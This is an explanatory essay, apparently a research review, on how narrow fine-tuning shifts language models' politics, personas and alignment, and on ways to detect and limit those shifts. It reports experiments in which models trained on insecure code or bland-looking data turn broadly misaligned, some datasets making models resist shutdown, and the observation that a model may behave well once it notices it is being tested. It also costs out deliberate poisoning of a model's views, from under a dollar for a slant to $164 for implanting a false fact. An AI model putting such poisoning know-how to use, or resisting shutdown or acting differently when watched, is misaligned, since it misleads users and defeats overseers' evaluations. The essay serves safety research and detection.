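Marks and colleagues use a version of the persona account to explain links such as those between free-market economics and country music, or between flawed code and world domination. In their account, each fine-tuning example is evidence about what kind of author the assistant is, and training makes the assistant more like a character who would plausibly have given the example's reply. Someone who inserts security holes into a customer's code is less likely to be a competent, well-meaning assistant and more likely to be malicious. Similarly, someone who uses bird names from the 1880s probably lives in the 1880s.

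A calculation shows how examples that look harmless one at a time could have a large combined effect. Imagine that the odds of the author being a committed free-market conservative, and not an ordinary assistant, start at 1 to 100. Each economics answer is only slightly more typical of the conservative, who is 1.1 times as likely to have written it. If the answers count as independent evidence, the odds after $n$ of them are

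$$\text{odds}_n=\frac{1}{100}\times1.1^{\,n}$$

| Examples | Odds | Probability of the conservative author |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 100 | 1% |
| 5 | 1.6 to 100 | 1.6% |
| 50 | 1.2 to 1 | 54% |
| 100 | 138 to 1 | 99.3% |
| 200 | 1.9 million to 1 | over 99.999% |

Five of these answers would give a moderator little reason to suspect anything, and putting them in a prompt would barely change the odds that a particular type of person wrote them. Two hundred answers would make the author's type almost certain. A model that infers this type of author also infers the author's opinions on crime and the environment, which would explain why its views shift on subjects that the training data leave out.

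Training isn't literally Bayesian updating, though. It adjusts the model's weights to make the example text more likely, by an amount that depends on settings such as the learning rate. Repeating the same 200 answers four times strengthens the effect, whereas a Bayesian would learn nothing from rereading them. The answers also aren't independent, because one model wrote them all from similar instructions. A model that assigned 99.999% probability to its new identity should answer like a conservative on everything, but the actual shifts were moderate. In a LessWrong discussion of *The persona selection model*, one commenter suggested that fine-tuning approximates Bayesian reasoning but usually gives each new document more weight than a pretraining document.

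The best behavioural evidence for the account comes from keeping a reply the same while changing what it implies about its author. Writing insecure code is no sign of malice if the user explicitly asked for it. According to Marks and colleagues, models trained on the same flawed code no longer become broadly misaligned when the training prompts request it. We would not expect this if the flawed code caused the misalignment by itself.

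Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion objected that the persona account would also have seemed confirmed if the model had stayed well-meaning after the training, because most insecure code comes from careless programmers, not malicious ones. One of the post's authors replied that the flaws in the training data look deliberate, and that nobody could have made a similar argument about the bird names. The commenter conceded that the bird-name result was harder to dismiss.

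By the calculation above, the rarity of malicious programmers matters little after 6,000 examples, as long as each example is even slightly more typical of malice than of carelessness. But if careless programmers would write exactly the same code, the ratio is 1 and no number of examples favours malice. The dispute is therefore about the details of the code. According to an estimate in the same discussion, about a sixth of the examples use a common shortcut that gives every user full access to a file. As the critic argued, predictions made before an experiment would test the theory better than explanations given afterwards.

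### Persona features and persona vectors

If fine-tuning selects a character that the model had already learned, the model's activations should show some trace of that character. Wang and colleagues looked for one with a sparse autoencoder that split GPT-4o's activations into 2.1 million features. They compared each feature's average strength before and after training on bad advice and selected the 1,000 that rose most. They then added each of these to the original model's activations to see whether it caused misalignment.

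Of the ten features that stood out, the strongest responds to toxic speech, especially quotations from morally dubious characters. The researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misbehaviour. Several of the other features respond to sarcasm, including long satirical passages of bad advice. Reasoning models that had been rewarded for wrong answers sometimes wrote openly about such characters, and one wrote that it had a "bad boy persona".

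*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four open models. Adding a single feature to an aligned model caused up to 62% of its answers to be misaligned. When the researchers searched a million web documents for text related to these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. This supports the idea that models learn the characters in pretraining and fine-tuning only strengthens them.

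Persona vectors are a simpler tool for the same purpose. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes them as patterns of activity that control a model's character traits. Researchers find the vector for evil by comparing the model's activations under an evil system prompt and a kind one, much as Kim and colleagues found their consciousness vector. Adding the vector makes the model behave worse. Both fine-tuning data and prompts can push the activations in its direction. Marks and colleagues see this overlap as a reason to think that training changes the persona in much the same way as context does.

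Anna Soligo and colleagues studied why a model trained to give bad medical advice also changes its behaviour on other subjects, arguing that broad misalignment is easy to learn and narrow misalignment is hard. According to the summary in *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, a generally misaligned solution consistently reached a lower training error than a narrow one. A plausible reason is that strengthening one existing feature makes thousands of bad replies more likely at once, while a narrow solution also requires the model to learn to limit those replies to medical questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to look for better-behaved solutions, but found none that fitted the training data equally well.

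### Overlapping features and similar prompts

Gouki Minegishi and colleagues propose a mechanism that doesn't depend on the model adopting a character. A network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the directions that represent them have to overlap. If $u$ and $v$ are two such directions of length one, adding $c\,u$ to an activation also changes its component along $v$ by $c\,(u\cdot v)$. For example, if $u$ represents "flawed code", $v$ represents "harmful intent", and their overlap is 0.2, adding five units of "flawed code" would also add one unit of "harmful intent". Training that strengthens one feature would therefore also strengthen features with nearby directions.

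The literal preference for turning right fits this account better than the theory that the model infers an author. But the two theories may be closely related. Graham and colleagues cite evidence that correlations in the training text determine which features overlap. If features overlap because the same people tend to write about both subjects, interference would produce something much like a persona.

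Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the persona account more firmly. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the activations for each of 822 prompts from real chatbot conversations lay from the average for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, the models gave the most harmful answers to the prompts closest to that average. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. In a similar test of a model instructed to be evil in its system prompt, the correlation averaged −0.08, so they conclude that fine-tuning does not install a general evil persona.

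Individual models varied widely around that average. In Olmo 3.1, the evil prompt produced a correlation of −0.66, close to the −0.65 from fine-tuning on insecure code, while in Gemma 3 the same prompt produced +0.69. The main correlations also come from whichever layer worked best. For the advice datasets, the closest prompts tended to be the most open-ended, which leave more room for a harmful answer anyway, although this did not apply to insecure code.

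Li and colleagues' other experiments are harder to dismiss. They rewrote the same bad content as either advice or computer code, and the code version caused about half as much misalignment, even though an author who gives dangerous medical advice should be equally suspect in either format. They also tested an earlier claim by Soligo and colleagues that misaligned models share a common direction in their activations. Directions from two advice datasets were similar, but those from advice and insecure code were almost unrelated. In the model trained on bad medical advice, removing its own direction cut misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised them to 15.3%.

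Wang and colleagues did find the toxic persona feature in both kinds of model. The results are compatible if the average difference between two sets of activations contains much more than one feature, or if GPT-4o differs from the open models. Even so, Li and colleagues' findings suggest that a fine-tuned model shows its new character mainly in situations that resemble its training. That weakens the simplest version of the persona account, in which the character is present in every situation.

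The spread between subjects also follows a regular pattern. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five open models on unsafe or sycophantic answers in one field and measured how often the same behaviour appeared in others. If $p_{\text{in}}$ is the rate in the training field and $p_{\text{out}}$ the rate in another, they found that approximately

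$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}})=\alpha+\beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve. With made-up values of $\alpha=-1$ and $\beta=0.5$, a model that gives unsafe answers in 50% of medical conversations would do so in 16% of conversations about home repairs. At 84% in medicine, the figure for home repairs would be 31%.

For a given pair of fields, models from different families fell on roughly the same line. Changing the learning rate or the length of training moved a model along the line but hardly changed its slope, so the behaviour spread less only when the model also learned it less well. The line predicted sycophancy well in models that weren't used to fit it. It was less accurate for unsafe answers, where it typically explained about two thirds of the variation.

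### Traits that pass through numbers

Subliminal learning is even harder to explain from the apparent content of the training data. In experiments by Alex Cloud and colleagues, a system prompt gives a "teacher" model a trait, such as an obsession with cats. The teacher continues lists of numbers, and a "student" model trains on the results. The numbers don't mention cats, yet the student sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) quotes one reply that began "Purrfect!" In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) study the more worrying case in which a student picks up a teacher's misalignment from data that look benign.

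The effect is associated with closely related teacher and student models, so Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers written by a Claude model. If they had trained their economics model on GPT-4.1's own output, hidden traces of the instructions used to generate that output could have caused the political shift.

The calculation about the conservative author suggests how the numbers might carry a trait. A teacher prompted with "You are obsessed with cats" may be very slightly more likely to continue a list with 982 than with 983 because of a quirk in its weights. A student with nearly the same weights shares that quirk, so thousands of such lists could add up to evidence that their author loves cats. The lists would not provide that evidence to a person or an unrelated model.

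Ishaq Aden-Ali and colleagues turned this idea into a way of selecting data. They score each reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ in an ordinary dataset by how much a system prompt $s$ makes the teacher more likely to write it,

$$\log p(y\mid s,x)-\log p(y\mid x)$$

and keep the replies with the highest scores. Training on the selected replies can then produce the trait, even though the teacher wrote none of them. Subliminal learning may still depend on how researchers train the student. The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* blames the LoRA method, but some of the clearest results come from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and the company doesn't disclose which method it uses.

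### Thousands of ordinary-looking datasets

Until recently, researchers had found only dozens of datasets with surprising effects, mostly by accident or by hand. Such datasets can also appear in commercial training. Ye and colleagues cite a dataset of business skills that made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, a problem discovered after the model's release.

Ye and colleagues automated the search for such data to find out how common they are. A program proposed datasets of about 150 questions and answers and trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model Qwen3 on each. It then repeatedly revised the datasets that came closest to producing a chosen behaviour while still looking ordinary. The researchers also adapted two methods from work on subliminal learning. The search produced 6,575 datasets for eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown and speaking as if from the 19th century. One contains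 everyday questions and answers with no sign of distress, yet the model trained on it repeatedly apologised when criticised.

Most of the effects seen in the small model also appeared in other models. When the researchers trained five other Qwen and Llama models on the datasets, 72% of the datasets had the same effect on all five. The figure was 85% for the 19th-century persona and 53% for the datasets whose effects were hardest to guess. Many of the effects were small, and some disappeared when the researchers repeated the training.

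Ye and colleagues then asked machine-learning researchers to read a sample of 64 datasets and choose which of the eight behaviours each would cause. Many datasets caused several, so random guessing would have been right half the time. The 21 researchers whose answers counted were right 63% of the time, and a version of GPT-5.6 was right 86% of the time. These figures overstate the model's lead, because it often answered "resisting shutdown", which two thirds of the datasets caused. When only the behaviour the search had aimed for counted as correct, the model scored 57% and the researchers 21%, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

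## Safety consequences and ways to detect and limit the shifts

Changing a model's politics took far less data than implanting one false fact. Graham and colleagues needed 50 to 200 examples to shift GPT-4.1's views on many subjects. The experiments in *ethics based refusals without ethics based refusal training* used 6,000 examples for Catholicism and 12,000 for the invented religion Gramenism. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents to implant a single false fact deeply. All of this training is cheap at current prices.

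### What the training would cost

Companies that rent out training charge for every token the model processes, and they charge again each time the training repeats the data:

$$\text{cost}=\frac{\text{examples}\times\text{tokens per example}\times\text{passes}}{1{,}000{,}000}\times\text{price per million tokens}$$

Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* listed Qwen3.8 27B, a mid-sized open model, at $4.103 per million tokens in November 2026. For the question-and-answer datasets, we assume 764 tokens per example, the average for a common instruction dataset in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026). We also assume that the religious training made one pass through its data, while Graham and colleagues made four.

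| Change | Tokens processed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ideological shift, 50 examples | 50 × 764 × 4 = 0.15 million | $0.63 |
| Ideological shift, 200 examples | 200 × 764 × 4 = 0.61 million | $2.51 |
| Catholicism | 6,000 × 764 = 4.6 million | $19 |
| Gramenism | 12,000 × 764 = 9.2 million | $38 |
| One deep false fact | 80,000 × 500 = 40 million | $164 |

The last row includes the 40,000 ordinary web texts that Slocum and colleagues mixed in, which are assumed to be as long as the synthetic documents. The researchers also trained a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, which Thinking Machines retired in June 2026. The company's prices for comparable models rise roughly in line with size, so training a 70-billion-parameter model might cost about $11 per million tokens, or $440 for the whole run. GPT-4.1 also costs more to train. At the $25 per million tokens listed in OpenAI's *Flagship models*, 200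 examples would cost about $15.

The table exaggerates the difference in cost between changing a model's politics and changing its factual beliefs. Graham and colleagues moved their model part of the way along a political scale, whereas Slocum and colleagues wanted a belief that would survive argument. Models began to believe plausible claims after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents. Training on those documents and an equal number of web texts costs between $8 and $41, about the same as training a model to adopt a religion.

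The estimate also leaves out most of the work, including designing, generating and checking the data and repeating failed runs. Slocum and colleagues paid about $80 to generate the documents for each fact. Together AI's *Pricing* also lists a per-minute charge for hosting the finished model. Testing can cost more than training. If the 27-billion-parameter model writes 1,000 test answers of 500 tokens each, the output alone costs $2.80, slightly more than training it on 200 examples.

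OpenAI is closing the fine-tuning service that Graham and colleagues used. According to a May 2026 notice on OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o*, the service is closed to new users, and existing users can keep using it for some months. This removes one way to cause such shifts, but people can still train open models on their own computers or on other companies' computers.

### Accidental changes

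A business could change its model's politics without meaning to. Some of Graham and colleagues' datasets resembled material a company might train on, and the resulting models gave answers no company would want. The model trained on workplace advice endorsed disruptive action against fascist organisers. The one trained on right-leaning answers about pricing and investment said the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, an antisemitic forgery, "hit a nerve".

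Another dataset consisted of advertising copy for food supplements. Research supported every claim, and all the doses were within studied ranges, but each answer promoted a product. After training on 50 examples, the model's score for correcting users' dangerous delusions fell from 0.74 to 0.59. The model also approved when a user who was describing grandiose delusions decided to stop taking antipsychotic drugs. Its mathematical ability stayed within one percentage point of the original model's, so a company that tested only accuracy would have missed these changes.

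The direction of an accidental shift can be hard to foresee. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one model to support teams from coastal cities and another to support southern teams, then asked each model nine political questions. Terry expected the coastal model to become more liberal and the southern one more conservative. The answers changed, but Terry found no clear reason for these particular changes. Training that removes a model's refusals can also affect its politics. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* reports that a version of Claude Sonnet 4 trained to comply with all requests was more willing to express unorthodox political views.

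These experiments show that accidental shifts are possible, but not how common they are. Graham and colleagues had a model write every answer from the same standpoint. A real company's data usually come from many employees and customers, whose slants may partly cancel out. The risk is probably greatest when a company has one model generate all its training data from one set of instructions, which is now cheap and common.

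### Deliberate changes and the Grok cases

Someone could use the same effect to change a model's views deliberately. Moderation is a weak defence because it screens individual examples for harmful content, and the shift in Graham and colleagues' models came from a pattern shared by many defensible examples. A government that controls the press can also affect models without training any, because articles from that press end up in other people's pretraining data.

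A chatbot's owner can change what it says faster by editing the system prompt than by training it. The best-known examples involve xAI's chatbot Grok. In May 2025, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and began publishing Grok's prompts.

In July, xAI added an instruction telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. Within days, Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". The company removed the instruction. It blamed an update that had restored old instructions and made Grok echo users' extremist posts, and said the underlying language model was not at fault. Under the persona account, a few lines about tone could have such a wide effect because they are evidence about what sort of character is speaking.

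A third case probably did involve training. Grok 4, which xAI released that same week, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question. The developer Simon Willison found no instruction to do this in the system prompt. According to xAI, the model reasoned that it had no opinion of its own and that xAI had built it, so it looked up what the company or Musk thought. xAI then changed the prompt to discourage this. A prompt can therefore hide a tendency in the weights, and the behavior may return when another business uses the same model with a different prompt.

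Anyone with access to the old and new versions of a model and its prompt could separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of training by testing all four combinations. Suppose the old model scores 0.60 on a left-right scale with the old prompt and 0.45 with the new one, while the new model scores 0.58 and 0.43. The prompt then accounts for 0.15 of the change and the training for 0.02. Users of a chat app can rarely run this test, because the company replaces the model and the prompt and doesn't keep the old versions available.

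### Evaluations that measure the wrong thing

Developers often judge a model's safety by asking what it would do or what it values, but its answers can mislead them. The Catholic model trained without refusals and Baines and colleagues' charter model, after it was given contrary examples, both professed values that they seldom acted on. An evaluation therefore has to test what a model does when acting on its professed values has a downside.

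Such situations are useful only if the model believes they are real. Sutradhar and Roger point out that a model may behave well because it has noticed it is being tested, and that implanted beliefs could prevent this. For example, a developer could train a model to believe it is not in an evaluation. Their first attempts to use this method in safety audits gave negative results, partly because the small models they studied already acted as if they believed what an ordinary prompt told them. Implanting a fact can also distort a model's other beliefs, so an evaluator who implants one is testing a somewhat different model from the one the public will use.

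Automated judges can rate incoherent replies as harmful. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned four small models on ordinary tasks and then gave them 1,840 unsafe requests. After Qwen3 4B was trained on one of these tasks, a school science quiz with single-letter answers, the share of its replies that a safety classifier rated harmful rose from 27% to 49%. Many of these replies were just a letter, which could not have helped anyone do harm. The researchers recommend measuring how fluent a model's text is alongside its safety.

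The measured change in safety also depended on the test. After training on school mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B was clearly safer than the original model on one set of unsafe requests and less safe on another. A researcher who used only one set could have confidently drawn the wrong conclusion.

Many claims about misalignment are based on incoherent models, including the one trained on insecure code, which often contradicted itself. A single answer expressing a desire for power is weak evidence that such a model has a goal it would pursue across conversations. The model might still do damage, but the appropriate safeguards would be those for an unreliable system rather than a determined opponent.

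### The weight of a model's testimony

Some researchers and users ask models whether they are conscious or suffer. How much an answer should count depends on how much more likely it is if it is true. If $C$ means that the model is conscious, then after it claims to be,

$$\frac{P(C\mid\text{claim})}{P(\text{not }C\mid\text{claim})}=\frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not }C)}\times\frac{P(\text{claim}\mid C)}{P(\text{claim}\mid\text{not }C)}$$

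Suppose someone starts with a 10% credence that a model is conscious. If a conscious model would claim to be conscious 60% of the time and an unconscious one 20% of the time, the claim raises the credence to 25%. Now suppose the developer has trained the model to deny being conscious, and it would do so 95% of the time whether or not it is conscious. Neither a denial nor a claim then changes the credence, because each is equally likely in both cases.

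Training can push a model's answer about whether it is conscious in either direction. James Chua and colleagues fine-tuned a model to claim that it was conscious and studied the preferences that emerged. Graham and colleagues tried to reproduce the results without training, by putting a few of the training examples in the original model's prompt. The prompted model scored 27.4% on average, close to the fine-tuned model's 31.5%, so a few examples of a model talking about itself were enough to produce many of the same statements. When a prompt told the model to adopt the persona, the score rose to 82.3%.

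A model's account of itself may also come from stereotypes. A comment on the Catholic experiment quotes an essay from the blog Astral Codex Ten, which says that Claude calls itself a genderless robot but, if a user insists, says it feels more female than male. The essay attributes this to the model imitating the kind of character who would be a helpful assistant, a role people associate with women. If so, the answer reflects what people have written about assistants, not anything Claude observed in itself.

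Models' statements about their experiences therefore need support from evidence that the same training didn't shape, though none of this shows that models lack experiences. The truth probes described earlier are one attempt to find such evidence, but they worked poorly under the prompts that produce the most striking claims. A model's statements would also be stronger evidence if its developer had kept discussion of machine consciousness out of its training data, because the model could not have learned them by imitation.

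### Testing before and after training

The most direct safeguard is to ask the original model and the fine-tuned one the same questions about subjects that the training data don't cover, and compare the answers. Graham and colleagues have released their questions and datasets, which makes this easier. The comparison should include leading questions, because the most extreme answers mostly appeared in response to those. It should also include control questions with no political content, to check that the judge's scores don't just reflect a change in tone.

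Someone who tests 20 unrelated categories, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even if training changed nothing. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but hides small shifts unless the company collects more answers. The test also covers only the subjects that someone thought of, so it could miss an unexpected effect, such as economics training changing the direction in which a model stirs soup.

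Graham and colleagues suggest that few-shot prompting with some of the intended training examples can give warning of a shift before any training. However, a prompt with examples of insecure code didn't reproduce the broad misalignment that training on such code causes. The researchers think fine-tuning can override a model's safety training but a prompt can't. If so, few-shot prompting is least reliable for predicting the most important shifts.

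Mixing in ordinary data is only a partial remedy, and it also makes the slant harder to detect by the method described next.

### Traces in the activations

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject changes a model's activations even when it reads something unrelated. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, turned this into a way to discover what someone has trained a model on. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 ordinary web texts and compared the activations at a middle layer for each of the first five tokens. If $h_i$ is the activation for text $i$ at one of these positions, the average difference is

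$$\bar\delta=\frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{i=1}^{10{,}000}\left(h_i^{\text{fine-tuned}}-h_i^{\text{original}}\right)$$

The web texts are unrelated to the training, so what remains after averaging is what the fine-tuned model adds to every text. The researchers interpreted this average difference, $\bar\delta$, by inserting it into a prompt to see which words it made more likely, and by adding it to the model's activations while the model generated text. With the difference added to its activations, a model that had acquired a preference for cats through subliminal learning wrote a joke about a barista that included "a cozy cat coffee".

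The researchers then gave this information to an AI agent running on GPT-5, which had to work out the purpose of the training. The agent investigated 33 models with implanted facts, misalignment, hidden words or a preference for cats. Another model graded its report from 1 to 5.

| What the agent could use | Found the broad purpose | Found most of the details |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 questions to the models | 91% | 30% |
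| Activation differences only | 82% | 24% |
| 50 questions to the models | 39% | 1% |

The 91% figure reflects a lenient standard. For the model that believed the false cake recipe, the agent only had to say that the training was about baking cakes, not that it had implanted a wrong temperature. Even this would be useful to a company that suspects its supplier's model. But a company that trained a model on its own economics answers already knows the subject. It wants to know whether the model's views on crime have changed, and the method might only identify economics as the subject of the training.

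The signal seems to come partly from overfitting. Because all the training documents share a subject, a model can predict them better by representing that subject all the time. When the researchers removed this constant component, the models got worse at predicting the training documents, and two of the three got better at predicting ordinary web text.

This explains why ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. Adding one web text for every ten training documents also weakened the signal considerably, and with equal amounts the agent no longer reliably identified even the broad purpose of the training. Slocum and colleagues' standard recipe for implanting facts uses equal amounts, and at that ratio Graham and colleagues' left-leaning model kept about half of its shift. A dataset could therefore change a model's views without leaving a trace that this method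 can detect, although nobody seems to have tested both effects on the same model.

Minder and colleagues warn that a detection method may look impressive on a narrowly trained model organism because the training left an artificially strong trace. A model that became misaligned during a developer's normal, varied training might show no such trace. They recommend mixing as much unrelated data into the training of model organisms as possible while keeping the intended flaw. But in one of three small models, even a little web text weakened the implanted facts.

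Persona vectors allow a more targeted check. If $v$ is the vector for a trait such as sycophancy, scaled to length one, a developer can track this quantity during fine-tuning:

$$\left(\bar h^{\text{fine-tuned}}-\bar h^{\text{original}}\right)\cdot v$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation over a fixed set of prompts. A steady rise is a reason to stop and inspect the data. Unlike the average difference, this measures a particular trait, so it could in principle reveal a political shift that has nothing to do with the subject of the training. It works only for traits that the developer has thought to look for. It can also fail when the same trait has more than one direction, as misalignment seems to. Graham and colleagues suggest using persona vectors to find out whether a single hidden identity causes the ideological shifts, but they haven't done so.

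### Developers' measurements and government rules

Some developers publish tests of their models' political bias. In October 2025, OpenAI described a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, some worded neutrally and others loaded toward one political side or the other. An LLM judge checked the answers for five faults, such as presenting a political opinion as the model's own or covering only one side. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 was about 30% less biased than its predecessors and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies in normal use showed political bias.

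In November 2025, Anthropic released a test that makes the same request from opposite political sides and checks whether the model helps equally well with both. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of pairs of requests, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%. Newer models have since been released, so the method is now more interesting than the scores.

A good score in such a test applies only to one model under one set of instructions. Grok 4's 96% is weak evidence of how Grok might behave on X with a different system prompt. Developers run the tests before customers fine-tune the models, so a company that adapts a model would have to repeat the test. The developers also chose the topics and judges in their own tests, although Anthropic published its test so that others could run it.

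Governments have started to regulate the views that language models express. President Trump's July 2025 order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", allows US agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It forbids developers to intentionally encode partisan judgments in a model's answers unless a user asks for them or can readily see them. Guidance for the agencies followed in December 2025. China has instead required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" since 2023.

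The American order covers only federal purchases, and its rule against intentionally encoding a slant would not apply to a developer whose model drifts because of innocuous training data. Vendors can also meet the transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, which would not reveal a slant in the weights. Testing the finished model would address both problems, but someone would have to decide which answers count as neutral.

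### Whether a model can be neutral

Jillian Fisher and colleagues argued in 2025 that political neutrality in AI is impossible, but that developers can approximate it. The choice of training text, the topics that count as political and the words used to describe them all favour someone. For example, training GPT-4.1 on Graham and colleagues' economics answers, which were meant to be balanced, moved it to the right. Either the answers were not balanced or GPT-4.1 was not neutral to begin with, and we can't tell which from the size of the shift.

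A defender of neutrality can reply that a model may have a viewpoint and still be neutral, as long as it treats people with different views alike, for example by writing equally good essays for and against lowering the voting age. Anthropic tests this with paired requests, which don't require anyone to decide where the political centre is. A model can also decline to give its own opinion, as Anthropic's system prompt allows.

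Treating both sides equally works well for the voting age but badly for evolution, where two equally persuasive essays would mislead the reader about the evidence. A developer therefore has to decide which disputes are open and which are settled. People with different politics disagree about how to classify some of them, such as whether a minimum-wage rise reduced employment. Equal treatment can remove much of a model's one-sidedness, but the developer still has to make these decisions. Publishing them would at least let users and buyers object.

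### Installing good values

The ease of changing a model also helps developers make it safer. In Kutasov and colleagues' tests, training on 3 million tokens of good advice nearly eliminated Claude Sonnet 4's harmful actions. One pass through that data would cost about $12 at the price used in the table above, less than the Catholic training. Training on advice about users' dilemmas carries over to the model's own conduct, just as economics training carries over to criminal justice. If a model learned only the exact behaviour in its examples, the developer would have to foresee every dangerous situation.

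Whoever trains a model last has the advantage in shaping its behavior. Baines and colleagues' charter model, for example, lost most of its fair conduct after training on a small number of contrary examples. A company that keeps its model's weights private and offers customers no fine-tuning can make sure that its own training comes last. Once it releases the weights, anyone with a few dollars can train the model further. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that directly rewarding good conduct made it harder for a prompt to dislodge. Making it resist further training is more difficult and has a drawback, since a model that nobody could retrain would also keep any bad values that its developer had installed by mistake.
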